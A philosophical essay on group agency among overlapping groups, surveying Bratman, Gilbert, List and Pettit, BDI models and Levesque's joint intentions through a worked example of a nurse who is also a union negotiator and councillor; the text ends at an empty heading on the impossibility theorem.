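# Overlapping groups of people and organisations as agents

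## Agents, groups and the ways groups overlap

A group agent is a group that has agency of its own, beyond that of its members. The usual examples are firms, courts, universities, churches and states. When a court hands down a ruling or a firm buys a rival, people find it natural to ask what the court thought or what the firm wants. Most people belong to several groups, so many groups share members, and two such groups can work together on one matter and against each other on the next. Most theories of agency began with a single person making decisions. Researchers in philosophy, economics, law and computer science have not settled how far these theories still hold when the agents are groups, and when those groups share members.

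For example, an invented town has a hospital, a nurses' union, and an elected council that pays part of the hospital's costs. Most of the hospital's nurses belong to the union, as do some retired nurses and some who work in clinics elsewhere. The hospital and the union fight over pay every spring, but every autumn they ask the council together for more money, because without it there would be little money for raises. Ada is a nurse at the hospital, a negotiator for the union and an elected councillor. Each group gives her a role, meaning a position that determines what its holder may and must do on the group's behalf. She has to get the best raise she can as a negotiator, but she also has to look after the town's budget as a councillor. If she learns the size of next year's grant in a closed council meeting, she has to keep it secret, even though her fellow negotiators would very much like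 to know it.

### What an agent is

Whether the union is an agent depends on the definition. A definition that required brains or feelings would settle the question in advance. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher List (2021) sets three conditions that require neither. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that encode how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. For example, List wants a cup of tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen, and goes there.

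Agency in this sense comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe each agent by a profile of seven capacities: representing the world, pursuing goals, attaching expected values to options, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva has these capacities only to a low degree. It cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle, which distinguishes it from a grain of sand drifting along the same path. Chai and Railton note that an organised group can both consist of agents and be capable of agency itself. On their scheme, a group may well have an uneven profile. For example, a union branch that plans years ahead but needs head office to approve every strike would be strong on planning and weak on autonomy.

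One way to find out whether something is an agent is to treat it as one and see how well that predicts its behaviour. Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the procedure. The observer decides to treat the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants given those beliefs. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will do what its makers built it to do. Hardly anyone can predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but assuming that it wants to keep its rook often works. Dennett concludes that anything for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions really does have beliefs. An obvious worry is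 that the strategy counts too many things as agents. Dennett applies it to thermostats, and recalls an electrician who explained lightning as wanting the best way to ground. List, who applies the test to organisations, requires more than an occasional lucky prediction: talk of the group's goals has to be indispensable for explaining what the group does.

The philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory adds plans to beliefs and goals. People have limited time and limited powers of calculation, and the world changes while they think. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, argue that plans make decisions manageable under these conditions. A person who has decided to buy a certain book has only a partial plan if they have not yet settled which route to take to the shop or which credit card to use. But they now know what to work out next (how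 to get to the shop), and they can rule out options that clash with the plan, such as spending all their cash at lunch when they mean to pay for the book in cash. A plan saves effort only if it is fairly stable, since somebody who reopens every decision at every moment gains nothing from having decided. It can't be immovable either, so Bratman and colleagues add an override that reopens a plan for review when something important enough turns up. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman lists the norms for such an agent: its plans should be consistent, it should fill in the means to its ends in time, and it should not drop its plans lightly.

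Computer scientists turned this picture into the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, motivate it with an air traffic management system they were testing at Sydney airport. The system needs beliefs because it gets wind readings only from some aircraft at some moments and must keep a running estimate of conditions. It needs desires because it has several objectives that may conflict, such as landing one plane at 19:00 and another a minute later while getting the most out of the runway. If it followed decision theory, it would recalculate the best course whenever anything changed, which takes too long. An ordinary program would carry on regardless, which is dangerous when the wind shifts. So the system also stores its current course of action, its intentions, and a rule for when to give them up. A "blindly committed" agent refuses any change in belief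 or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A "single-minded" one lets new beliefs overturn them, and an "open-minded" one lets new desires do so too. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) still counts BDI among the major models for building agents in universities and industry. According to the survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), the label now covers a philosophical view of people as planners, a family of formal logics, and a good deal of working software.

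### Acting together and being one agent

Writers on groups use "joint", "shared", "collective" and "group" agency rather loosely. Shussett reports in the 2024 encyclopedia entry *Group Agency* that "joint" tends to be used for small groups and "collective" for large ones, but size matters less than how a group is put together.

Suppose pay at the hospital falls behind, and over a year forty nurses leave one by one for better jobs, so a ward closes. The closure is the combined effect of many separate acts and is not itself anyone's act. Suppose instead that the forty agree to walk out together on Monday morning. The walkout is one act done by many people, each playing her part in something they mean to do together (philosophers call this state of mind a shared intention). Unlike the nurses in either case, the union has rules for admitting members and counting votes. It holds a position on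 pay from one year to the next, and would still hold it if Ada and half the others retired. If the union qualifies as an agent, it is one agent made of many people.

In *Joint Actions and Group Agents* (2006), Philip Pettit and David Schweikard distinguish joint actions, such as a walkout, from group agents, such as a union. They argue that people can act jointly to bring about almost any result, but that a group agent exists only where people act together to build a single centre of attitudes and action that is consistent enough to count as rational. List makes the same distinction. When workers strike, or villagers cooperate to provide a public good, the agents are still the individual workers and villagers. Group agents usually depend on joint action to get anything done, so a union can strike through its members, but a strike alone doesn't prove that there is a group agent behind it.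 Disagreement among the members doesn't rule one out either, since the union can make this year's demand even if Ada thinks it is too high.

Many philosophers doubt that a group of people can be a single agent. Shussett traces this doubt to two assumptions in the analytic tradition: that action requires an intention, and that an intention exists inside one person's head. Together, these assumptions seem to rule out group intentions, so talk of what a union wants can only be shorthand for what certain members want. List replies that economists model firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If they cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing goals to them, that is a provisional reason to think that firms and states have goals. This argument gives no reason to ascribe goals to the group of people who happen to be walking down a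 street, since nobody explains anything by doing so.

The reply depends on the word "cannot". A patient enough observer might explain everything the union does by following each member, rule and vote, and a sceptic will say that treating the union as one agent is merely a convenient shorthand. Even quite technical work has not settled where to draw the line. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) opens by asking when it makes sense to view a group of agents as one agent, and raises the practical concern that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose goals belong to none of them.

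### Overlapping, nested and coinciding groups

Groups can share members in different ways. The union and the council are *overlapping* groups because Ada is in both and each has members the other lacks. The hospital and the union also overlap, but they share far more members. The hospital's emergency department and the hospital are *nested* groups, since everyone in the department is also in the hospital. *Coinciding* groups have exactly the same members but are still distinct. Suppose the six nurses on the union's pay committee are also the only members of a pub quiz team. The committee can turn down the hospital's offer but the quiz team cannot, which is a difficulty for the view that a group is nothing more than the people in it.

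These relations concern only membership and hold whether or not any of the groups is an agent, so they are easy to write into a computer model. *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research* (2020) describes simulations in which one management accountant belongs to a business unit, a network of accountants from across the firm, and an advocacy group for employees of a particular cultural background. A modeller can represent this by listing the accountant as a member of each group. It is harder to decide how the groups and their members should affect each other. If the network settles on a standard way of reporting, its accountants will report differently to the managers of their own units. Through its members, the network has then changed how those units work, although the units' managers had no say in the decision.

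When one group is part of another, it can be unclear which of them acted. If a hospital's emergency department turns away a patient it should have admitted, did the hospital turn the patient away? *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) finds that existing logics of action tend toward one of two extremes. In some, a group brings about whatever any smaller group within it brings about, so the hospital is responsible, but so is the group made up of the emergency department and the town's bakers. In others, a group never brings about what a smaller group within it did, so the hospital isn't responsible, whatever its policies were. Neither fits the way people ordinarily assign responsibility, which requires knowing how the smaller group is connected to the larger one and not just who their members are.

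### Swarup's argument

The computer scientist Samarth Swarup came to overlapping groups through the harms that generative AI may do to people. In *Agency in the Age of AI*, Swarup (2025) proposes a single framework that treats these harms as losses of agency. He starts from the planning theory and the BDI model, then imagines an adversary who wants to reduce some agent's agency, and finds six ways the adversary could do it. The examples here suppose that the hospital's managers are trying to weaken the union.

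- **Block its actions.** The managers hire temporary staff, so that a strike closes no wards.
- **Spoil its planning.** They keep changing the timetable for talks until the negotiators have no workable strategy.
- **Steer its desires.** They persuade the members that a new staff room matters more than pay.
- **Steer its beliefs, so that it thinks its goals are out of reach.** They convince the union that the hospital is nearly bankrupt.
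- **Corrupt the way it forms beliefs.** They flood the members' forum with invented figures until nobody can tell a good source from a bad one.
- **Leave it only bad options.** They prepare to hand the work to a contractor, and the union can choose between lower pay and lost jobs.

Most of these used to require far more power than the attacker was likely to have, at least against whole populations. Swarup worries that generative AI makes some of them easy, because it can produce customised messages in bulk.

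Swarup infers from the six attacks that agency is "fundamentally a multi-agent phenomenon", and that a full theory of it needs a setting with several agents. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because he grants that one can still speak of the agency of a single agent. Timaite and Castelle (2025) go much further in *Agents Without Agency*. They deny that agency is a property of an individual at all, and hold that it emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer. The six attacks don't support that view, because each presupposes a target that already has its own plans, desires and beliefs to interfere with.

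Even the weaker conclusion needs some care, because Swarup also says that the same losses can occur without an adversary. Someone takes a programming course to get a job, but by the end AI tools have cut the demand for programmers. That person is left with bad options, as in the sixth attack, though nobody intended it. So a loss of agency doesn't by itself require a second agent in the theory. The theory needs one to explain how the loss develops, because an adversary watches the new plan and moves to defeat that one too, while a slump in hiring doesn't respond to what the job-seeker tries next. Swarup touches on this when he asks for a theory in which agents monitor themselves, since an agent that can't detect an attack will go on replanning while every plan fails.

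Swarup mentions overlapping groups in a single sentence, where he says that the picture is more complicated in reality because agents can be overlapping groups of individuals or organisations, any of which can be one another's allies or adversaries. He gives no example or model, which leaves much to work out in the case of the town. The attacks make sense against the union only if it has beliefs and plans, which Swarup takes for granted. His idea of an adversary also doesn't fit the hospital, which wants a smaller wage bill in the spring but has no general wish to see the union helpless. In the autumn, the hospital needs a union that can make a convincing case to the council. For groups like these, being an adversary has to be relative to a particular matter.

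In the thought experiment, the agent and the adversary are separate and each has its own beliefs, but Ada belongs to both sides. If the managers give her false figures to mislead the union, she will also take them into the council chamber, where the hospital badly wants people to trust its accounts.

Swarup writes that Bratman has extended the planning theory to small groups, but that neither that theory nor the BDI model can yet handle the general case. For the extension, Swarup cites only Bratman's *Shared Agency* (2013), so his assessment does not cover Bratman's later work on institutions.

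## Planning theories from one person to an institution

Bratman begins with the norms for one person's plans, uses the same norms to explain how two people act together, and in his later work builds on both to explain institutions. He adds as little as he can at each step. Swarup holds that this approach extends no further than small groups. Whether Swarup is right depends on what Bratman adds at each step and on how belonging to more than one group affects those additions.

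### One person's plans

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) starts from the norms that apply to a single planner: consistency, stability and what he calls means-end coherence, which is working out the means to one's ends in time.

A person's plans should all be consistent with one another, whoever else they involve. If Ada intends to spend Saturday on the picket line and also at the council's open day across town, she has to change one of those plans, even though neither group has made a mistake. This norm doesn't apply between strangers, so Ada and someone she doesn't know can both plan to buy the last ticket for a concert without either being irrational. A theory of acting together therefore has to explain how separate people come to fit their plans together almost as if the plans belonged to one person.

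### Sharing an intention

Suppose Ada and her fellow negotiator Ben are going to sing a duet at the union's Christmas party. Bratman gives five conditions that together are enough for them to share an intention to sing it.

- Each intends that they sing the duet, which is more than intending to sing one's own line. To keep the definition from going in a circle, "sing the duet" means here only that the two lines sound together, whether or not anyone is acting jointly.
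- Each intends this to happen partly because the other intends it too. Bratman wants to exclude the traveller who gets a companion to Boston by throwing him into the trunk of the car.
- Each intends that their more detailed plans will mesh, and that each will respond to what the other does. Plans mesh if it is possible to carry them all out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, one person plans to paint a house green all over and the other to paint it purple all over, so they don't share an intention to paint it. Ada and Ben have to settle on a key.
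- Each will keep the intention only as long as the other does, other things being equal. Half a duet isn't much fun.
- All of this is out in the open, so each can know it about the other. Philosophers often ask here for common knowledge, where each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Once these conditions hold, Bratman needs no special norm for groups, because the norms of individual rationality already explain why each person cooperates. Ada intends that she and Ben sing the duet. If Ben loses his place, she will hum him his note, because they can't sing the duet while he is lost. This is ordinary means-end coherence. She also won't drown him out, because that would be inconsistent with her intention.

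Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, objects that a person can intend only to do something herself. On this view, Ada can't intend that she and Ben both sing, because Ben's singing isn't up to her. Bratman answers that she needs only enough confidence that Ben will keep his intention if she keeps hers, and that the two intentions will then lead to a duet. That seems reasonable for two people who know each other's circumstances, but less convincing when one of them also answers to another group. How far Ben can count on Ada then depends on what the council may ask of her, which he may have no way of finding out.

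Chess is a harder case than singing. Stoutland lists a game of chess beside a string quartet as something that people do together, and most of Bratman's conditions fit it. Each player intends that they play, neither moves the other's pieces, and the game ends if one of them goes home. But some of their plans don't mesh. Ada plans to trap Ben's queen and Ben plans to save it, so they can't both succeed. If Bratman's condition that plans mesh covered everything the players plan during the game, nearly all competitive games would fail it. This wouldn't refute Bratman, because he offers sufficient conditions and not necessary ones, but we couldn't then use his theory to decide whether chess players act together.

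It is better to apply the condition only to plans for holding the game, such as which board to use, who plays white and how long each player has. The pressure to help has the same limit. Ada will pick up a bishop that Ben has knocked onto the floor, but she won't warn him that he is about to lose it. People can therefore share an intention and still oppose each other fiercely, as long as their plans fit together at some level. In the spring pay talks, for example, both sides intend to meet and reach a deal, but each plans to get the better of it. Bratman counts bargaining among the activities for which a shared intention provides a framework. The participants don't need the same motives either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes representatives of rival parties who pass a law together, although each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

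### What people who act together owe each other

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks this account misses something. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) imagines José and Marta walking to the bank together. If José stops dead halfway, Marta can demand an explanation, and even demand that he start walking again. It is not obvious that a passer-by could do the same. Norms of planning don't explain her complaint very well, because if José has changed his mind, stopping doesn't conflict with any intention he still has.

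According to Gilbert, two people have a collective goal when they have jointly committed themselves to endorse that goal "as a body", meaning that their actions together should resemble those of a single person who endorsed it. In the basic case, they create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it, in conditions of common knowledge. Afterwards neither can cancel it alone, unless they had some other understanding from the start, like the two acquaintances in Gilbert's example who stroll up Fifth Avenue together for as long as it suits them both. Because both helped to make the commitment, each owes it to the other to keep it and has the standing to demand that the other do the same.

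These obligations are not moral ones in the usual sense. They hold between people doing something wicked together and, according to Gilbert's *A Theory of Political Obligation*, even between people who were forced into the arrangement. They hold only "all else being equal", so a party can sometimes be right to break them.

Gilbert also differs from Bratman on private goals. She allows that Marta may be secretly planning to end the walk halfway by starting a quarrel, and José by complaining about his knee. In her view, they still have the collective goal of getting to the bank, because they made the commitment and haven't cancelled it. Bratman requires each of them to intend that they get there, and neither does, so his account gives no reason to say that they share the intention. Gilbert's view is useful for describing a negotiator who privately hopes the talks will fail but has the same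 obligations to her side as everyone else.

Bratman replies with the example of a string quartet whose members are devoted readers of Ayn Rand and insist that nobody owes anybody anything. He argues that they can still play together, and that their interlocking intentions explain how. He agrees that people who act together usually do have obligations to each other, but he traces these to promises, reliance that one person has encouraged in another, and other ordinary moral sources. Gilbert and Bratman also each claim to have the simpler theory. Gilbert's has one clause where Bratman's has five, but Bratman's uses only materials that a theory of individual planning already needs. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, doubts that this makes Bratman's theory simpler. Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, suspect that intuitions about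 such cases clash partly because researchers have mostly studied them by informal methods. It is natural to say that José and Marta owe each other something, but less natural to say this of the quartet, and neither example settles what to say about the other.

Raimo Tuomela, a Finnish philosopher, looked instead at the reasons for which members act. Someone in the "we-mode" acts as a member of the group, for the group's reasons, while someone in the "I-mode" acts for private reasons, even if these happen to favour the group. Ada might ask for a six per cent raise because the union has resolved to get it, or because she wants a new kitchen. She could behave the same way in the talks in either case until the managers quietly offer her a promotion. The promotion would pay for the kitchen, so only the union's resolution would still give her a reason to hold out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia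 of Philosophy, Tuomela's we-mode requires group reasons that all the participants share, whereas Bratman lets each singer or painter have her own reasons.

### One person in two undertakings

Now suppose Ada has agreed with Ben to hold out for six per cent, and with her fellow councillors to keep the town's spending flat. At first she thinks she can do both, but after reading the hospital's accounts she concludes that she can't.

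For Bratman, it would be irrational for Ada to keep both intentions, so she has to give up at least one, but the norm of consistency doesn't determine which. Her decision then affects people who had no conflict themselves. Ben's intention was going to last only as long as Ada's, so if she drops out and he learns of it, their shared intention is liable to lapse. In a larger committee the others might carry on without her, but Bratman's lecture leaves aside how the interdependence works in larger groups.

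On Gilbert's account, discovering that the two commitments clash doesn't cancel either, because Ada can't cancel either one by herself. Ben has the standing to demand that she hold out, and the councillors have the standing to demand that she hold spending down, so whatever she does, somebody is entitled to rebuke her. Joint commitment alone does not determine which of them she should disappoint, all things considered.

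It may also matter to whom Ada owes each commitment. Heim, in *Commitments in Groups and Commitments of Groups*, distinguishes the content of a commitment from its holder, the party to whom that content is owed. He argues that individual-level and group-level commitments can have the same content but different holders. If so, Ben might be able to release Ada from what she owes him without releasing her from what she owes the union.

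Tuomela's distinction suggests a different diagnosis. Ada has the union's reasons when she acts as a negotiator and the council's when she acts as a councillor, and within each role it is clear what she should do. But neither group's reasons settle which role she should act in now, and if she decides by asking what would be best for her own career, she is reasoning in the I-mode. We would then expect people like Ada to argue for higher pay as negotiators and lower spending as councillors, and to run into trouble only when a single action, such as passing on information, counts in both roles.

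### Teams that report failure

The most precise account of what teammates have to tell each other comes from computer science. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with two drivers in a convoy, where the leader is to guide the follower until the follower knows his way home. Suppose each intends only to do his part as long as the other does his, and both know this. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, his goal is impossible, so he gives it up and may simply speed away. Even without such a discovery, the follower might stop with engine trouble and the leader might drive on, assuming that the follower now knows the way.

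A single agent has a *persistent goal* if it believes that something isn't yet true, wants it to become true, and goes on wanting this until it believes that the thing has come true, will never come true, or is no longer worth wanting because the original reason has lapsed. This definition can't be extended to a team simply by treating the team as one agent and replacing belief with mutual belief. A person who learns that a goal is impossible knows enough to drop it, but when one member of a team learns this, the team as a whole does not yet know it.

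So Levesque and colleagues introduce a *weak goal*. Let p be the thing that Ada and Ben are trying to bring about. Ada has p as a weak goal if she doesn't yet believe p and wants it to come true, or if she believes that p has come true and wants the two of them to believe this mutually, or if she believes that p will never come true and wants them to believe that mutually. Ada and Ben then have a *joint persistent goal* that p, for a reason q, when the following hold:

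1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that they both want p to become true eventually.
3. They go on mutually believing that each has p at least as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

It follows that each member of the team has p as a persistent goal of her own. It also follows that if one of them privately discovers that p is impossible, she drops her commitment to p and becomes committed to making its impossibility mutually believed. This duty to tell her teammates lasts until they all know, and it explains why the follower in a convoy has to signal before he turns off. According to Levesque and colleagues, it also explains why contracts normally specify something concrete to deliver, because the parties have to be able to show each other that they have performed. In *Teamwork*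 (1991), Cohen and Levesque present this communication as the extra work required to share a load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

Programmers have built versions of this duty into teams of BDI agents. *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming* (2011) describes agents that each have a copy of the team's plan and a set of private beliefs. Real mutual belief would require endless layers of beliefs about beliefs, so these systems use an approximation: an agent treats something as mutually believed if it privately believes that all its teammates believe it. The systems draw on the theory of Levesque and colleagues to decide what an agent must do when it privately comes to believe a fact that ends the team's current plan.

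### The closed session

The theory has a surprising result in Ada's case. Ada and Ben have a joint persistent goal that the hospital sign a six per cent raise by 30 April. In March, the council votes in closed session to cut the hospital's grant, and Ada sees at once that the raise is now impossible. The councillors also have a joint goal of publishing the budget in June without any leak beforehand. Ada shares that goal, so she has a persistent goal of her own to keep the vote secret until June.

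Levesque and colleagues assume that an agent's goals are consistent with its beliefs, so Ada can no longer want the six per cent raise. She doesn't believe that the union has won it either. The only way she can still have p as a weak goal is to want its impossibility to become mutually believed. In their notation, where □¬p means that p is false from now on, ◇ means "at some point", and MB stands for mutual belief, this is

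BEL(Ada, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(Ada, ◇ MB(Ada, Ben, □¬p)).

The union's requirement that Ada tell Ben and the council's ban on telling him only appear to conflict, because the formula requires her to tell him "at some point" and sets no deadline. Ada can stay silent through April and tell Ben in June, and the definition is still satisfied. She may not even have to tell him, because by 1 May everyone will see that the raise hasn't come. Meanwhile, Ben has turned down an offer of two per cent, which the hospital could have afforded in April but not after June. The team has wasted its effort on an impossible goal, which the duty to tell was supposed to prevent.

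The obvious requirement to add is that Ada should want Ben to know while the news can still affect what he does. She then can't have both goals. Levesque and colleagues assume that an agent's goals are consistent, so their logic doesn't allow her to be torn between them. If she stays loyal to the council, she has no goal of informing Ben in time, and she no longer has p as a weak goal in any of the three ways. This violates the third condition in the definition, that the teammates go on mutually believing in each other's weak goals until they agree on how things stand. Ada knows her own goals, so she can't believe that she still has this weak goal, and mutual belief requires her to believe it. Ben has no way of knowing this, so he still thinks that they are a team.

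The failure is also retroactive, because the third condition concerns the future, and if it breaks down too early, it was never true. Levesque and colleagues use this reasoning to reject their own first attempt at a definition. So Ada and Ben never had a joint persistent goal, even in February, because of a meeting in March. It would be far more natural to say that they had one and that Ada then let Ben down.

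If Ada tells Ben instead, the problem moves to the council. The councillors' goal of a budget without leaks is now impossible, and Ada knows this but the other councillors don't. The duty to tell therefore requires her to tell them that the secret is out, which means confessing.

The definition does contain an escape clause, because the reason q can include a condition such as "as long as neither of us has a duty to keep secrets from the other". But the parties can dissolve the commitment only once they mutually believe that q has lapsed, so Ada has to tell Ben that she has such a duty. If she tells him the morning after a closed budget meeting, he can probably guess what she heard there. If she had stepped back from the talks in January, before anybody knew the figures, he would have learned nothing from it. This is a good reason to require people with two roles to step aside before they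 hear anything confidential. In a footnote, Levesque and colleagues add that it would be better to let agents rank their goals and drop any that conflict with a more important one. That would help Ada only if she already knew whether the union or the council came first.

Overlap can undermine a joint commitment even if the council never tells Ada anything. Discussing treaties, Levesque and colleagues point out that suspicion at any level rules out the mutual belief that a joint commitment requires. Once Ben suspects that Ada might hold something back for the council's sake, they no longer have a joint commitment by this definition, however loyal she is.

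Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts describe the silent Ada differently. Bratman's theory gives no ground for saying that she and Ben still share an intention, because she no longer intends that they win the raise and no longer responds to Ben's efforts in a way that would help them get it. Gilbert would say that the joint commitment still holds and that Ada is breaking it, perhaps justifiably. Gilbert's description fits best with Ben's likely reaction in June, which is to think that Ada should have told him because they were supposed to be in it together in April.

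### Institutions built from rules

The conditions that work for two people like Ada and Ben fit a hospital badly. Brown (2025) explains why in *Bratman on institutional agency*. An institution can keep an intention while its staff come and go. Some of its members don't know or don't care what it intends, and many never deal with each other. Bratman took up these problems in *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), three years before Swarup's paper.

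In a review with the same title, Roth (2023) explains that Bratman doesn't treat an institution as a small group scaled up. The surgeons in one operating theatre may share an intention, but the surgeons, porters and accountants of the whole hospital usually don't. In Bratman's account, social rules hold the parts together, an idea he takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hospital staff might regularly brief the next shift before going home without having a rule about it. The practice becomes a rule when they treat it as a standard and criticise themselves and others for falling short. Bratman interprets this attitude as a shared policy, which is a standing intention about what to do whenever a certain situation comes up. A nurse who skips the briefing is then acting against her own policy, and her colleagues can criticise her for inconsistency without showing that the rule is a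 good one.

Not everyone needs to share the policy. Bratman distinguishes the *kernel* of a rule, the people who share it, from its *penumbra*, the people who go along with it for other reasons. A temporary nurse may brief the next shift only because the hospital won't pay her otherwise. Roth thinks this concession creates a problem for Bratman. Bratman introduced shared intention to explain the special way in which people who act together can guide and criticise each other, but people in the penumbra respond to the rule strategically, as they would to the weather. Roth asks why the theory needs shared intention at all if strategy explains so much of what goes on in an institution. Bratman can at least answer that somebody has to treat the regularity as a standard, because otherwise there would be no rule for the others to respond to.

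Some of the rules are procedures for settling questions, and these turn a collection of habits into an institution. They can give authority to particular people, for example by letting a council meeting decide the size of a grant by majority vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, Bratman requires an institution to have a rich web of procedural rules that are consistent and interlock, though none of them has to be supreme. The rules interlock when, for example, a drug company's procedure for choosing what to make selects penicillin and its procedure for advertising then has to produce advertisements for penicillin.

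An institution's procedures can produce an intention that is the institution's own. The council intends to cut the grant if it votes for the cut and the vote then works as an intention would, setting officials to look for ways to make the cut and ruling out plans that conflict with it. Brown reports three further conditions. The result must be consistent with the institution's other results, unless an authorised rule for settling conflicts permits it. It must tend to shape later thought and action, and the members must not disagree too much about the relevant facts and means.

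Bratman (2021), in *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions*, says that an institution can intend something without its members having a matching shared intention, and without the institution having the wide range of other mental states that a person has. For example, a medical charity may intend to send supplies to a certain country. Some of its people want to reduce suffering, others want to keep a promise to donors, and others think that the law requires it. The charity itself need not have a position on the reason. *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism* (2023) describes such an institution as a real whole, made from individualistic parts, with only a limited range of mental states. Roth wonders whether such a state is really an intention, since a person's intention comes with reasons that make sense of it. Bratman answers that institutional intentions are a distinct kind of intention.

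Brown's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns belief. Bratman says an institution accepts whatever its procedures favour, and believes what it accepts if the acceptance is closely tied to evidence. But an institution's evidence can't be whatever its procedures take in, since an oil company might exclude good climate science and include fringe theories because they suit its business. Brown also considers the view that an institution has all the evidence any of its members has, known as pooling, and objects with a case of harassment in a university department. Only the harasser and the victim know about it, and the department has excellent procedures for dealing with complaints. It seems wrong to say that the department has evidence of harassment and is doing nothing.

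Pooling seems even less plausible when groups share members. Ada knows about the cut and belongs to the union, so if evidence is pooled, the union would have evidence of the cut as soon as the council voted for it. No council with a union member on it could keep anything from the union, even if that member told the union nothing. Ada's learning a fact isn't enough for the union to have it. Presumably she also has to report it through a channel that the union recognises.

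### Institutions with members in common

Swarup's remark that the planning theory has been extended only to small groups is therefore out of date. The book covers institutions such as professional associations and city councils, according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Books in Brief*, and these are similar to the groups in Ada's town.

The book's account can also handle opposition between institutions, up to a point. The consistency requirement applies to the results of one institution's procedures, so the hospital can intend to hold the raise to two per cent while the union intends to get six, without either violating it. Ada can also belong to both the union and the council without merging them, because Bratman tells institutions apart by their webs of rules, not by their members. But the rules of different institutions can interlock too. The council's vote on the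 grant fixes much of what the hospital's own procedures can decide, just as the choice of penicillin fixed the advertising. If interlocking rules make something a single institution, it isn't obvious why the council and the hospital count as two institutions.

In Roth's account of the book, Bratman uses overlapping populations to explain how an institution lasts as one generation of members gradually replaces another under similar rules. This overlap is between stages of one institution, so the explanation doesn't cover what happens to the rules of two institutions when they conflict for a member who belongs to both at the same time.

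Bratman's theory suggests part of an answer. Suppose Ada is in the kernel of both groups. She shares the union's policy that negotiators tell each other whatever bears on the talks, and the council's policy that closed sessions stay confidential. In March the two policies clash, and consistency requires her to revise one. She might stop sharing the council's policy and keep its secrets only because leaking them is an offence, which would move her into the penumbra of that rule. Her behaviour would look the same from outside, but the other councillors could no longer criticise her for going against a policy of her own. One such member makes little difference to a council, but if most of the councillors were also in the union, the kernel might have hardly anyone left in it.

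Within an institution, a rule for settling conflicts can deal with such a clash. The union and the council share such a rule only if some larger institution supplies it, for example a state with a law on councillors' outside interests. The planning theory can then treat both groups as parts of that larger institution. It has no comparable resource for two groups that recognise no common authority, so Swarup's complaint still holds in that case. The complaint also holds for the BDI model. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) still presents the model as an account of the mental states of an agent, and the team versions add a duty to inform one's teammates but no rule for cases where another team forbids it.

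The alliance in the autumn, when the hospital and the union go to the council together, raises a different difficulty, because each institution would need beliefs about what the other intends. Under Bratman's conditions for a duet, each would intend that they make the request together, partly because the other intends it, and their plans would mesh. Their procedures could produce such intentions, and a public statement would make them known. But an intention of this kind is of little use to the union unless it can believe that the hospital will stand by the joint request, and Brown finds belief the least secure part of Bratman's account of institutions.

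## Groups that form judgments of their own

Brown's objection to Bratman concerns the evidence an institution has. Groups would have another problem forming beliefs even if their evidence were perfect and all their members were honest. The simplest way for a group to form a belief is to vote, but a group that votes on several connected questions can contradict itself even if none of its members does. Christian List and Philip Pettit start from this problem and argue that some groups are agents in their own right, with views that can differ from those of nearly all their members.

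### Majorities that contradict themselves

Suppose the union leaves its pay demand to three negotiators, Ada, Ben and Carla. They agree that the union should hold out for six per cent if, and only if, the hospital can afford it (p) and the nurses would strike for it (q). Ben thinks both are true. Ada thinks the hospital can afford it but doubts that the nurses would strike. Carla is sure the nurses would strike but thinks the hospital can't afford it.

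| | p: the hospital can afford it | q: the nurses would strike | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | yes | yes | yes |
| Ada | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three negotiators' beliefs are consistent. But if the union believes whatever most of them believe, it believes that the hospital can afford the raise and that the nurses would strike for it, and denies that both are true. In practice, if the union settles for less, it also can't explain why to Ben, because the majority has voted down every reason anyone could give him.

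The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this pattern in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) retells their example, in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires a valid contract and a breach of it. The judges split as the negotiators do, so a majority finds a valid contract and a majority finds a breach, but only one judge finds the defendant liable. List and Pettit call the general problem a discursive dilemma because it can arise wherever people discuss connected questions and then vote on them.

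The same thing happens when either of two grounds is enough for a conclusion. In an example from Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), an appellant should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if somebody forced a confession. One judge finds only the inadmissible evidence, another finds only the forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two of the three judges would grant the retrial, although a majority rejects each ground.

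The dilemma can also arise when the questions come up at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. Any group that pursues a purpose for years will build up commitments like these, so it can't avoid the dilemma by taking one question at a time.

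### The impossibility theorem

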